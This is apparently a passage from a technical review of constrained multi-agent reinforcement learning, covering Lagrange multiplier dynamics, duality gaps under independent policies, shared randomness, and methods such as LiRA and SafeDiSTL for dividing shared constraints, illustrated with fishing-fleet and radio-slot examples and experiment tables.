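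Other effects are harder to correct. If each agent reduces its own use by enough to remove the whole excess, the group overcorrects. Agents that learn at different speeds respond to a price change at different times. Their exploration also makes the measured cost noisier, which especially affects derivative control. Agents with independent policies may also cycle because no price leads them to the constrained solution.

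### Multipliers that keep growing

The multipliers grow without limit for the fleet that cannot both earn 4 and keep depletion within 2, but the fleet's behaviour may look stable. With small dual steps, its effort settles near 0.53, where it earns about 3.9 and depletes the stock by about 2.1. This effort minimises the sum of the squared violations, so the compromise depends on the units used to measure earnings and depletion.

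A multiplier can also run away when the constraints are compatible but the agents are slow to find a policy that meets them. If the fleet stays at full effort for 40 rounds before it learns to respond to the price, a step size of 0.25 raises the multiplier to 20. Even if the fleet then adapts immediately, it stays in harbour for 35 rounds while the multiplier falls back to 2.5. Control engineers call this "wind-up". Capping the multiplier at 3 would reduce the wait to one round.

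To keep large multipliers from making policy updates too big, Mingxu Zhang and colleagues follow Stooke and colleagues in dividing the penalised objective by 1 + λ, to give

(J − λC)/(1 + λ)

Normalising the multiplier makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1 without changing the best policy for a given λ. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) includes this step in a framework for specifying behaviour through constraints. Normalisation keeps the updates moderate but does not stop λ from growing. At λ = 99, reward has a weight of only 1%, so the agents may learn little about their task.

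### The troubles of fixed penalties

A fixed penalty avoids wind-up and oscillating multipliers, although several agents can still destabilise one another's learning. Its problems come from the size of the weight. If the weight is too large, the penalty can outweigh the reward and teach agents to do nothing, such as a fleet learning never to leave harbour.

If the weight is too small, the agents can behave as before despite the penalty. At a weight of 1.2, the penalty subtracts 4.8 from the fleet's reward of 5 per trip, and the fleet still goes out every day. A designer who sees the total reward fall might think the penalty is working. In the warehouse, two methods with pre-selected weights exceeded the capacity of the human stations, and one of them emptied no containers.

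### Diagnosing a training run

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier move in waves, with the multiplier lagging | Dual steps too large, or agents learning slowly | Cut the step size to a tenth and see whether the swings shrink |
| Average cost meets the threshold, but many saved policies do not | Error cancellation, or ties between policies | Test each saved policy separately, then retrain with the average multiplier fixed |
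| Swings appear after adding agents | A stronger combined response to the price | Divide the excess by the number of agents |
| Multiplier keeps growing while cost stays above the threshold | Conflicting constraints, or no compliant policy found yet | Train for the constraints alone, without reward |
| Multiplier stays at its cap while cost is too high | Cap too low, or constraints that no policy can meet | Raise the cap and see whether cost falls |
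| Multiplier is high, cost is far below the threshold and reward is poor | Wind-up after a long period of violations | Restart from the same policy with a lower multiplier |
| Under a fixed penalty, agents do almost nothing | Weight too large | Plot reward and penalty separately, then lower the weight |
| Under a fixed penalty, total reward falls but cost does not | Agents absorb the penalty | Compare the cost with that of agents trained without a penalty |

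## When agents act independently

The multiplier method works for a single agent because the duality gap is zero. When several agents sample their actions independently, the gap can be positive. The method may then move between policies that all violate the constraints, however small the dual steps are.

### Two agents and one slot

Suppose two agents share a radio channel that has one slot per round. An agent that claims the slot alone gets a reward of 1, but if both claim it, their messages collide and neither gets anything. The agents try to maximise their total reward, and a fairness constraint requires each to average at least 0.2 per round.

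If both can see the same coin toss, one claims the slot on heads and the other on tails. Each then gets 0.5, and the total is 1. Without a shared coin, agent 1 claims the slot with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, so their expected payoffs are

agent 1: p(1 − q), agent 2: q(1 − p)

With p = q = 0.5, each agent gets 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The agents can raise the total slightly by favouring one of them. At p = 0.553 and q = 0.447, the payoffs are 0.306 and 0.2, for a total of 0.506. This is the highest total that meets the constraint if the agents use the same probabilities in every round.

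With one multiplier for each agent's minimum, the Lagrangian is

(1 + λ₁)p(1 − q) + (1 + λ₂)q(1 − p) − 0.2(λ₁ + λ₂)

For any fixed q, this is linear in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 is optimal for agent 1, and the same holds for agent 2's choice of q. The best joint policy therefore gives the slot to the agent with the larger multiplier in every round. If the multipliers are equal, either agent can have it, but any division between them scores worse. The upper bound g reaches its minimum of 1 when both multipliers are zero, so the duality gap is 1 − 0.506 = 0.494.

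This is worse than the ties that arise with a single agent, where the constrained solution is still among the optimal policies at the right multipliers. Here, the policy with probabilities 0.553 and 0.447 is not optimal for any pair of multipliers.

Suppose both multipliers start at zero and agent 1 gets the slot. The dual step leaves λ₁ at zero and raises λ₂ to 0.2η, so agent 2 gets the slot next. Then λ₂ drops to zero, λ₁ rises to 0.2η, and the agents keep swapping. Every saved policy gives one agent nothing, even though each agent averages 0.5 over training. Retraining with the average multipliers doesn't help, because they are equal and the best policies at equal multipliers are the same two unfair ones.

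A fixed penalty fails for the same reason, because it amounts to the Lagrangian with constant multipliers. A violation penalty can work. If the agents lose k for each unit by which an expected payoff falls short of 0.2, giving one agent everything scores 1 − 0.2k. The constrained optimum scores 0.506 and incurs no penalty, so it is the best policy whenever k exceeds about 2.47.

The agents may still not find it. If agent 1 always claims the slot and agent 2 never does, neither can improve the score by changing its policy alone. Even if they adjust together, keeping p + q = 1, the score at k = 3 falls at first. It returns to its starting level only when agent 1 claims the slot 60% of the time and agent 2 claims it 40%. The penalty also depends on expected payoffs, which the agents must estimate over many rounds.

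### Why the gap appears

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) trace the problem to how often agents visit states and take joint actions in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The single-agent proof relies on averaging these frequencies across two policies, and independent policies generally cannot reproduce that average. In the slot game, "agent 1 always claims" and "agent 2 always claims" are both independent policies, but averaging their frequencies gives the shared coin toss, which agents acting independently cannot reproduce.

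For two agents with two actions each, independence requires that

P(both claim) × P(neither claims) = P(only 1 claims) × P(only 2 claims)

With the shared coin, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25. Chen and colleagues derive a general version of this condition and add it to the linear programme for constrained problems. The condition is quadratic, and they know of no algorithm that solves the resulting problem in polynomial time. The problem is easier with a single agent, because a linear programme is then enough even with constraints. It is also easier for a team without constraints, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

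The duality gap is exactly the value the team loses by not having a shared random signal. For any fixed multipliers, the agents face a team problem without constraints. They can reach its best value without randomising, so a shared signal doesn't help them, and the lowest upper bound is the same with or without it. With the signal, the single-agent result applies and the agents can reach that bound.

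The paper's example is a matching game in which two agents choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 at each step if they match. One safety score counts the steps on which both choose 0, and another counts the steps on which both choose 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 2, and each safety score must be worth at least 1/8. Agents with a shared coin can match every time and earn 2. Independent agents do best when each chooses 0 with probability 1/4 (or each with probability 3/4), which earns 5/4, a gap of 3/4. When Chen and colleagues ran the multiplier method on this game, it alternated between "always 0" and "always 1", each of which leaves one safety score at zero.

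### What the gap does to the guarantee

Many constrained multi-agent algorithms, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, use Lagrange multipliers with independent policies. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier convergence proofs for such methods either assumed a zero duality gap or showed only that training converges to a point where the gradient is zero.

Their own theorem covers a method that solves the team problem almost exactly before each dual step, caps the multipliers and draws its final policy at random from all T rounds. On average, this policy's reward falls short of the constrained optimum by no more than an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For the constraints, they multiply each expected violation by the cap on its multiplier and bound the sum by

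(a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T) + 2Δ

where Δ is the duality gap. For a single agent, Δ is zero and the bound vanishes with enough training. With a positive gap, the second part remains however long the agents train. The slot game fits this pattern, because training produces a total of 1, almost twice the constrained optimum, at the expense of fairness.

The bound on violations seems too optimistic, even for the matching game. Every policy in training misses one threshold by 1/8. If both agents flip fair coins, they satisfy both thresholds with a margin of 3/8, so the theorem's formula gives a cap of about 14.7. The weighted violation is then 14.7/8, or about 1.83, which exceeds the 2Δ of 1.5. The error is probably in the proof, which compares the multipliers in training with a reference that changes from round to round, although the argument needs a fixed one. The qualitative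 conclusion still holds, since more training does not remove the violations.

### A shared signal

The most direct remedy is to give the agents a common source of randomness. They could start from the same random seed or read the same public number at each step, which the designer would add to each agent's observations. The agents can then imitate a single controller, which closes the gap. Ties remain a problem, however. In the slot game, a coin of any bias gives a total of 1, so agents that maximize only the total have no reason to prefer a fair coin to letting agent 1 win every time.

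State augmentation deals with both problems. The policy observes the multipliers, and the dual steps continue after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train the agent on many combinations of states and multipliers, so that it learns a good response to each. They prove that, in the long run, the agent meets every requirement with probability 1 and its expected reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. B is the most by which a requirement's reward on one step can differ from its threshold. In the slot game B is 0.8, so with η = 0.1 the loss is at most 0.032 per round.

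The proof is for one agent, but it should carry over to a team that finds the best joint policy for every combination of multipliers, because that policy doesn't need to randomise. In the slot game, the rule would be "the agent with the larger multiplier claims the slot, and agent 1 claims it if they are equal". The agents then take turns and the total is 1, more than the 0.506 available to independent agents, because the multipliers act as a shared memory of who has had too little. Alternation spoiled training before, but it works here because it happens within a single policy that the agents keep running after training.

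*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) uses this oscillation to make agents alternate between tasks. The agents pass multipliers to one another over a communication network and don't need to know one another's states. The paper proves that the agents can meet the requirements and tests the method on a simulated monitoring task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, 2025) takes a similar approach to requirements that depend on the joint state of all agents, and the agents rotate among these requirements.

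The agents do need to agree on the multipliers. If each believes that its own is larger, both claim the slot and neither gets it. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), which uses a related method, finds that the constraint violation shrinks with more rounds of communication, a better-connected network, smaller dual steps and more flexible policies. Taking turns also makes the outcome fair only over time. With one slot, no method can satisfy a requirement that both agents get something in every round.

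### Training without multipliers

Chen and colleagues drop the multipliers but keep the policies independent. Their "primal" algorithm works directly on the constrained problem. In each round, it checks the constraints in random order. If it finds one that the agents violate by more than a set tolerance, all agents update their policies to improve the safety score for that constraint. Otherwise, they update to increase the reward.

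The duality gap does not affect this method, but the "advantage gap" does. Each agent estimates how much its own action helps, given how the others usually behave. The advantage gap is the largest difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of these estimates. The gap is zero when the agents' contributions are additive, as when each boat's catch is unaffected by the others. It is nonzero in a matching game, where the value of choosing 0 depends on what the other agent chooses.

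Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on two small games. In the matching game described above, the primal algorithm came close to the optimum from all five starting points. For example, agents that began by choosing 0 with probabilities 0.45 and 0.3 both ended near 1/4. The policies met both thresholds after about 2,500 rounds.

In the second game, the multiplier method succeeds and the primal algorithm can fail. The agents earn 1 only when both choose 0, and a single safety score counts all matches, with a threshold of 1.8 out of a possible 2. The optimal policy is for both agents to always choose 0, and the multiplier method finds it in its first round. Under the primal algorithm, if agent 1 starts by choosing 0 with probability 0.7 and agent 2 with probability 0.3, each moves towards what the other does more often. Their probabilities shift towards 0.5 and always add up to 1, so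 the safety score never exceeds 1. A small disturbance would probably let the agents escape, because this failure requires a special starting point, unlike the multiplier method's failure in the first game, which happens wherever training starts.

These examples show that neither method is always better, but they give little evidence about which works more often in large problems. If the agents keep alternating after a large cut in the step size, a designer can add a shared random number to their observations before switching methods. If the agents then settle on a policy that meets the constraints, a lack of coordination probably caused the alternation.

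### Papers that claim a zero gap

Some papers claim that the duality gap is also zero for several agents. Papers disagree partly because they allow agents to use different kinds of policies. Chen and colleagues allow only policies that depend on the current state. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) studies teams whose members see different things and may also base their actions on the time and on everything they have observed so far. Each agent still randomises separately.

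Agents can close the gap in the repeated slot game by choosing actions based only on the time step, with agent 1 claiming the odd rounds and agent 2 the even ones. With γ = 0.9, agent 1 gets about 53% of the discounted total and agent 2 about 47%. Using the time step also closes the gap in the first matching game. If both agents choose 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, they earn the full 2, and each safety score is worth 1.

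| Slot game | What the agents may use | Best total per round |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Own coins, with fixed probabilities | 0.506 |
| Repeated | The round number | 1 |
| Repeated or played once | A shared coin | 1 |
| Played once | Own coins and any memory | 0.506 |

The last row is a problem for Khan and Subramanian's theorem. In this game the agents compete for the slot only once, so they cannot take turns and have no history to use. The game meets the theorem's assumptions, including Slater's condition, yet its gap is 0.494. The proof lets each agent draw a whole policy at random at the start and treats the set of such independent draws as convex, but, as in Chen and colleagues' analysis, an average of two independent draws is generally not independent.

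*Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu) claims a zero gap under a stronger version of Slater's condition. This version requires that, whatever the others do, every agent can bring the shared cost below the threshold with some margin by changing only its own policy. The slot game doesn't meet this condition, because an agent cannot get its 0.2 if the other always claims the slot.

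The stronger condition is not enough either. Suppose two boats can haul a large net together. They earn 10 if both go out, 4 if both stay in harbour to mend the net, and nothing if only one goes out. A joint trip depletes the stock by 1, and average depletion must not exceed 0.5. Either owner can reduce depletion to zero by staying in harbour, so the condition holds. With a shared coin, the boats go out together half the time and earn 7 on average. Acting independently, they do best when each goes out with a probability of about 0.71, which earns them only 5.34 on average. The multiplier method's lowest bound is 7, at λ = 6, so the gap between the bound and the best independent result is about 1.66.

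The proof again assumes that the distributions the agents' policies can produce form a convex set, which is true only if the agents can correlate their actions. For teams, at least, it is therefore safer to read both theorems as results about agents that share a random signal. Feng and colleagues' algorithm draws its final policy at random from the policies of all training rounds. If all agents use the same draw, they share such a signal, but the policy they draw may still break the limit.

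### Agents with their own goals

When each agent pursues its own reward, the usual target is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its reward by changing only its own policy within the constraints.

An equilibrium of this kind can be poor for everyone. In the slot game, suppose each agent now cares only about its own payoff. Claiming the slot is never worse for an agent than waiting, so without a constraint both may always claim it and get nothing. With the constraint, each agent claims more often until the other's payoff falls to the fairness minimum of 0.2. There are two equilibria: both agents claim the slot 72% of the time, or both claim it 28% of the time. Each agent gets exactly 0.2 in both, less than the 0.25 they would get by each tossing a fair coin to decide whether to claim.

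*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which, when any one agent changes its policy, a single "potential" function changes by as much as that agent's own return. Examples include traffic congestion and teams with a shared reward. The paper proves that maximising the potential within the constraints gives a constrained Nash equilibrium. It also proves that the duality gap can be positive, so the multiplier method may return unsafe policies.

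The potential does not measure the common good. In the slot game, it is the probability that at least one agent claims the slot, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Within the constraints, it is highest at the equilibrium where each agent claims the slot 72% of the time, so they collide in more than half of the rounds.

Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids the duality gap by having agents take turns to learn. It starts from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent computes its best permitted response to the others' current policies, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. Training stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. Finding each response is a constrained single-agent problem, which has no duality gap, and every joint policy along the way satisfies the constraints.

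In the slot game, both agents start with a probability of 0.5. Agent 1 raises its probability to 0.6, agent 2 then raises its own to 0.67, and they continue until both are near 0.72. The algorithm reaches a permitted equilibrium, as guaranteed, but both agents end up with less than they had at the start. When the agents don't know the environment, the paper's bound on the number of samples needed for this guarantee grows steeply with the episode length. It grows with the eighth power if the agents have a simulator, and with the tenth power if they have to explore safely without one.

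*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) keeps the multipliers and does not require a potential. For the current multipliers, the agents solve a "Lagrangian game", an ordinary game in which their rewards include the constraint costs weighted by the multipliers. They then simulate this solution for a fixed number of steps, update the multipliers from the measured costs and solve the next game. The main result is that the sequence of solutions forms a "nonstationary" Nash solution of the constrained game. As with state augmentation, this solution changes over time, so a designer cannot simply deploy the policy from the last round.

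The outcome can also depend on which equilibrium the agents find in each Lagrangian game. Suppose both multipliers in the slot game enter both agents' rewards. Then, whatever the multipliers' values, it is an equilibrium for agent 1 to always claim the slot and agent 2 to never claim it. If only agent 1 changed its action, the slot would stay empty, and if only agent 2 did, they would collide. The agents could therefore stay in this equilibrium while agent 2's multiplier grows without limit. To share the slot, they have to switch together to the equilibrium that favours agent 2.

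A referee can coordinate the switch. In *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), a referee draws a joint action and recommends to each agent its own part. The policy is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation, with the multipliers included in the payoffs. In the slot game, the referee can toss a fair coin to decide which agent to tell to claim the slot and which to tell to wait. The agent told to wait gains nothing by claiming the slot, because that would cause a collision. Each agent gets 0.5 on average, even though both are self-interested.

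## Dividing a shared constraint among agents

A limit on a group's total cost leaves open how much each agent has to cut back. Suppose two fishing fleets share a threshold of 4 on their combined depletion. Each depletes the stock by 4x at effort x. The small fleet earns 10x − 5x², and the large one earns twice as much at every level of effort. Without the limit, both would fish all day, earning 5 and 10 and depleting the stock by 8. They have to halve that total, and they can do so in many ways:

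| Division | Effort (small, large) | Earnings (small, large) | Total earnings | Earnings lost (small, large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for both | 0.33, 0.67 | 2.78, 8.89 | 11.67 | 44%, 11% |
| No fleet may lose over 30% | 0.45, 0.55 | 3.50, 7.95 | 11.45 | 30%, 20% |
| Same effort | 0.50, 0.50 | 3.75, 7.50 | 11.25 | 25%, 25% |
| Small fleet stays in harbour | 0, 1 | 0, 10 | 10.00 | 100%, 0% |

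Every row meets the sustainability constraint exactly. A single multiplier of about 1.67 produces the first row, which has the highest total earnings because the last unit of depletion earns both fleets the same amount. In that row, the small fleet loses 44% of its income and the large one only 11%. A designer who looks only at total depletion and total earnings will not notice this disparity. Preventing it requires a separate fairness constraint, and here a 30% cap on losses lowers total earnings by less than 2%.

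### Central, local and averaged multipliers

In the simplest arrangement, a coordinator adds up all the agents' costs, updates a central multiplier λ with a dual step, and sends the same λ to every agent. If no coordinator can see all the costs, each agent could instead get an equal quota and adjust its own multiplier.

Local multipliers of this kind fail when agents need different amounts. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* shows this with seven simulated buildings that share a power grid. Each building minimises its electricity bill and may postpone some demand, but must meet all of it in the long run. Average grid use must stay below 27% of peak demand. Two buildings need twice as much as the other five.

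In round numbers, suppose the five small buildings need 1 unit each and the two large ones need 2 each, for a total of 9, and the limit is 9.45. Dividing the limit equally gives each building a quota of 1.35. The small buildings need less than that, but no policy can meet the large buildings' demand within the quota, so the large buildings' multipliers keep rising. In the experiment, these multipliers hit their cap of 15. The group stayed within the grid limit, but only by postponing demand indefinitely.

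The remedy is for each building to average its multiplier with those of its neighbours in a communication network. At every step, building i makes two updates:

1. λᵢ ← [λᵢ + α(own grid use − equal quota)]₊
2. λᵢ ← λᵢ − ε(λᵢ − average of the neighbours' multipliers)

Neighbours exchange a single number. The slack of the small buildings now offsets the excess of the large ones, and all the multipliers settle near a common value. The policies take the multiplier as an input, so the researchers could run the same trained policies with and without averaging. With averaging, the buildings met both the grid limit and their demand. They also met both at limits of 30% and 40% of peak demand, where the buildings without averaging failed again. At 20%, averaging did not help.

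The researchers also compared averaging with a coordinator that always knows total grid use. Over ten runs, energy costs were only 0.09% higher with averaging, and average grid use was 44.89 kWh under both methods, below the limit of 47.14. The test was probably easy, because buildings that must eventually meet their demand have little control over their average use. The multipliers differed more, at 1.49 with averaging and 2.11 with the coordinator.

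In other networks, the averaging rule could let the group exceed its limit, because the common value it produces weights each agent in proportion to its number of neighbours. The dual steps then respond to a weighted total instead of the true one. Suppose three agents are connected in a line, each with a quota of 1. The middle agent has two neighbours and gets a weight of 1/2, and the others get 1/4 each. If the outer agents use 2 each and the middle one uses nothing, the weighted average is exactly 1 and the multipliers don't rise, although the group uses 4 and its limit is 3. The rule would avoid this if every pair of neighbours gave each other the same weight when averaging.

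The method scaled to 1,000 agents, and its running time grew in proportion to their number. Buildings of the same type share a policy, and training the two policies took about 27 minutes. This scaling depends on the strong assumption that no agent's actions affect another agent's state or reward, which is roughly true of buildings on a grid but not of boats fishing the same stock. Because the agents agree on a common price, they divide the burden as in the first row of the table.

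### Learning each agent's share

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, make the division itself something to learn. Their method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), keeps one multiplier for the total cost and gives each agent i a share ρᵢ of the penalty. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1. With N agents, agent i pays

price per unit of shared cost = Nλρᵢ

so equal shares give everyone the usual price λ. In the fishing example, shares of 1/3 for the small fleet and 2/3 for the large one lead to equal effort. The multiplier settles at 1.875, and the fleets pay 1.25 and 2.5 per unit. Changing the shares does not loosen the limit, because λ adjusts until total depletion is back at 4.

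Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents with their own rewards. Each set of positive shares gives one generalised Nash equilibrium. As the shares change, the equilibrium moves smoothly and every binding cost stays exactly at its threshold, but the total reward can change. The proof requires concave rewards, convex costs, a condition that makes the equilibrium unique, and a fixed set of binding constraints, and neural networks violate these conditions.

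In one of the paper's examples, each agent has a preferred action and loses half the squared distance between that action and the one it takes. If the agents must cut back by 5 in total, an agent with share ρ cuts back by 5ρ. Two agents with equal shares lose 3.125 each, or 6.25 together. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, they lose 8 and 0.5, or 8.5 together, although the total cutback is the same.

Equal shares are best in that example if both agents count equally. The same holds in any convex problem where each agent's reward depends only on its own actions, because a planner maximising total reward would also penalise every agent at the same rate. Unequal shares can help when agents affect one another's rewards. In a second example, two agents share two resources. Agent 1 harms agent 2 by using the first resource and benefits it by using the second. Agent 2's use has the opposite effects on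 agent 1. The best division gives agent 1 three-quarters of the penalty for the first resource and a quarter of the penalty for the second, which reduces the total loss from 0.5 to 0.375. Using the same shares for both resources could not achieve this reduction.

Agents in training are seldom at an equilibrium, so LiRA judges the shares by their effect over the next few policy updates:

1. Save the current state of training.
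2. Start several copies from it and train each for a few updates with the current shares.
3. Measure the total reward of each copy in new episodes, leaving out the penalties.
4. Estimate how a change in the shares would affect this total, and adjust them to raise it.
5. Discard the copies and continue the real training from the saved state with the new shares.

The estimate in step 4 combines two effects. Different shares change what agents learn from a given batch of data, and the changed policies then collect different data. The second effect appears only after the first update, so the copies need at least two updates.

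### What the learned shares achieved

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with a separate multiplier for each agent. The table gives averages over three training runs, or six for driving. The inventory task has a second constraint, which all methods met on average.

| Task | Agents | Total reward: equal shares | Total reward: separate multipliers | Total reward: LiRA | Cost: equal shares → LiRA (limit) |
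|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings (thousands) | 3 | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 | 28.44 → 28.73 (28.76) |
| Managing inventory (millions) | 400 | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 | 21.51 → 21.30 (20.35) |
| Harvest | 7 | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 | 33.2 → 36.8 (68) |
| Driving | 4 | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 | 1.017 → 0.890 (1) |

In the cooling task, separate multipliers gave exactly the same result as equal shares. The multipliers started equal and were all updated using the same total cost, so they stayed equal. Giving each agent its own multiplier therefore does not divide the burden unless the multipliers are updated using different information.

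Cao and colleagues examined one run of this task, in which the buildings' combined electricity use should not exceed a cap. With equal shares, Buildings 1 and 2 were often too cold and Building 3 was often too warm. LiRA gave Buildings 1, 2 and 3 shares of 0.395, 0.387 and 0.218. All three then used less electricity. Comfort scores rose by 4,430 in Building 1 and 480 in Building 2, and fell by 30 in Building 3.

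This improvement is real, but it probably came from a larger penalty pushing half-trained agents to cool less, rather than from choosing a better equilibrium. Less cooling made Buildings 1 and 2 more comfortable as well as cheaper to run, so agents that had fully learned their own task would have cooled less under any shares. Each building trained on only 3,600 steps of data. LiRA also collected more than twice as much additional data for its copies, and the paper does not report how equal shares would do with similar extra training.

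The result also depended on the method's settings. The researchers tried six alternatives, changing the number of copies, the number of updates or the step size for the shares. Three earned less than an equal split did, and all six exceeded the electricity limit on average.

The results on the other tasks are also hard to interpret. In Harvest, the cost was only about half its limit, so the multiplier should have been close to zero by the end of training, leaving almost no penalty to divide. In the inventory task, the total improved by less than 1% and one of the two costs remained above its limit. LiRA's driving results look better, with more reward and fewer safety events than either alternative, but its reward had a standard deviation of about 20 between runs.

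Even where LiRA works as intended, it maximises a sum of rewards and places no limit on what any one agent may lose. If one agent can comply with little reduction in the total, maximising the sum favours giving that agent most of the burden, however low its own reward already is. The sum can give more weight to some agents' rewards, but the experiments weighted all agents equally. Outside the cooling task, the paper reports only group totals, so readers cannot tell how the 400 inventory agents shared the losses.

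### Charging agents for their influence

LiRA gives each agent one share that applies in every state. SafeDiSTL, by Zheng and colleagues, instead divides the cost at each moment according to how much each agent's action influenced the violation. The multiplier still depends on the undivided cost.

SafeDiSTL defines the cost of an episode as its worst violation. It adds to the team's cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far, so violations of 0, 2, 1 and 3 add costs of 0, 2, 0 and 1, which total 3. To divide an added cost, the method works backwards through a differentiable simulator to calculate how much a small change in each agent's action at that moment would have altered the episode's smallest safety margin, including any delayed effects. Each agent receives a cost proportional to this influence, scaled so that the average across agents equals the added cost. If three agents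 have influences of 6, 3 and 1 and the added cost is 2, they receive costs of 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6.

Zheng and colleagues tested what this adds by running the same method with equal penalties for all agents. The package task in this test has one obstacle, and the traffic figures are relative to agents trained without a constraint.

| Task and measure | Charged by influence | Charged equally |
|---|---|---|
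| Package: goal reached without a violation | 35.6% | 0.2% |
| Navigation: goal reached without a violation | 43.9% | 2.6% |
| Traffic: completed trips | 0.714 | 0.786 |
| Traffic: time above the limit | 0.003 | 0.005 |

When all robots received equal penalties, they kept the package clear of the obstacle in 74% of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5%. Most of them apparently learned to avoid penalties by no longer making progress. Penalizing each robot according to its influence allowed one to steer while the others kept pushing. The advantage shrank in harder versions of the task, and with three obstacles only 3.5% of episodes succeeded.

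In the traffic task, equal charges led to more completed trips with almost no extra time above the limit. This is probably because all six regions send cars into the same centre, so their influence is similar and an equal division is about right. Attribution seems most useful when agents have different roles that change during an episode.

SafeDiSTL measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. A robot that pulls the package away from an obstacle can have as much influence as one that pushes it closer, and the method would assign both the same share of the cost. Zheng and colleagues also caution that dividing the cost changes the direction of learning, even though the shares add up to the correct total. The agents may therefore learn a different policy from the one that solves the original problem. Unlike LiRA, SafeDiSTL divides the cost without considering how much reward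 each agent loses by complying.

### What agents need to exchange

Distributed primal-dual methods let agents update their policies and multipliers without a central learner. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise their average reward while each stays within its own limit. Each agent still needs information about the others' multipliers, because its actions affect whether they stay within their limits. Some earlier methods gave every agent access to all the multipliers, which Dai and colleagues regard as a privacy risk.

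In their method, each policy takes account of agents up to κₚ links away in the network. An agent receives

- states and actions from up to 2κₚ links away,
- rewards and costs from up to κ + 2κₚ links away, where κ is an extra distance that the designer chooses,
- and policy parameters and multipliers from immediate neighbours only.

Neighbours also share their estimates of every other agent's parameters and multipliers. The paper proves that these estimates converge to the true values, so each agent eventually learns the others' supposedly private information, even though the method limits direct exchange. It also requires much more communication and memory than averaging a single multiplier, but it can handle agents that affect one another's states.

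Ignoring distant agents introduces an error, and the paper's bound on this error shrinks as κ grows. The experiments set κ and κₚ to 1 and γ to 0.9, so the shrinking factor in the bound is still 0.9² = 0.81. With κ = 20 it would be about 0.11. Dai and colleagues also note that their convergence theorem does not guarantee that the final policy satisfies the constraints.

The test of the method used a simulated wireless network, a five-by-five grid of agents that send packets to shared access points. A packet can get through only if no other agent uses the same access point at the same time. Each agent may transmit in at most about 36% of time slots, after discounting. In 16 training runs, the method achieved a higher average return than MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier distributed method, and it brought transmissions within the limits sooner. However, the test provides little evidence about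 local information, because the agent in the middle of the grid is at most two links from every other agent.

Limits like these can also coordinate agents that exchange no information. Suppose four agents share one access point, and each always has a packet to send and transmits at random with probability p. The fraction of time slots in which a packet gets through is 4p(1 − p)³. Self-interested agents have no reason to transmit less often, and if all of them transmit in every slot, nothing gets through. If p is capped at 25% and each agent transmits at the cap, a packet gets through in 42% of slots. With a cap of 50%, this falls to 25%.

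The agents can follow such limits without knowing one another's policies, costs or multipliers, but somebody has to choose the limits. Equal limits also raise the problem of the seven buildings, since an agent with few packets leaves part of its allowance unused while a busier one has to drop packets. A limit on how often agents transmit also does not determine when they do. As in the slot game, taking turns would do better, but it requires a shared clock or another common signal.

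## Comparing the two approaches in experiments

An experiment that changed only the dual step would show what adapting the weight achieves, but few published comparisons isolate that step. Alqithami's shipping study has no emissions data, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test their fairness constraint against a fixed penalty on the same measure. Other studies include both approaches, or a carefully tuned penalty, but their results often depend on something other than the dual step.

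### AdaFair-MARL

*AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison for fairness. Three agents with different skills resuscitate a patient in a simulated hospital. They have to fetch a backboard, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. The team earns reward for each step it completes. An agent's workload is the number of tasks it has completed, and the fairness measure is Jain's index of the three workloads.

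The constrained version subtracted λ(τ − F) from the reward, where F is the current index and τ is the lowest acceptable value. The multiplier λ started at 0, changed through dual updates with a step size of 0.01 and could not exceed 20. The comparison teams used a fixed weight of 0, 10 or 30 on a fairness penalty from the group's earlier work. All teams learned with QMIX, which trains agents together but lets them act separately. Each version had five training runs of 1.25 million steps, with 50 steps per episode.

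| Version | Task success | Final λ | Jain's index | Episodes meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0 | 83% | 0 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | not given |
| Fixed weight 10 | 87% | 10 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | not given |
| Fixed weight 30 | 90% | 30 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | not given |
| Threshold 0.55 | 93% | 3.6 ± 3.1 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 100% |
| Threshold 0.65 | 90% | 5.6 ± 2.1 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 100% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 90% | 7.4 ± 7.6 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 99% |
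| Threshold 0.85 | 86% | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 99% |

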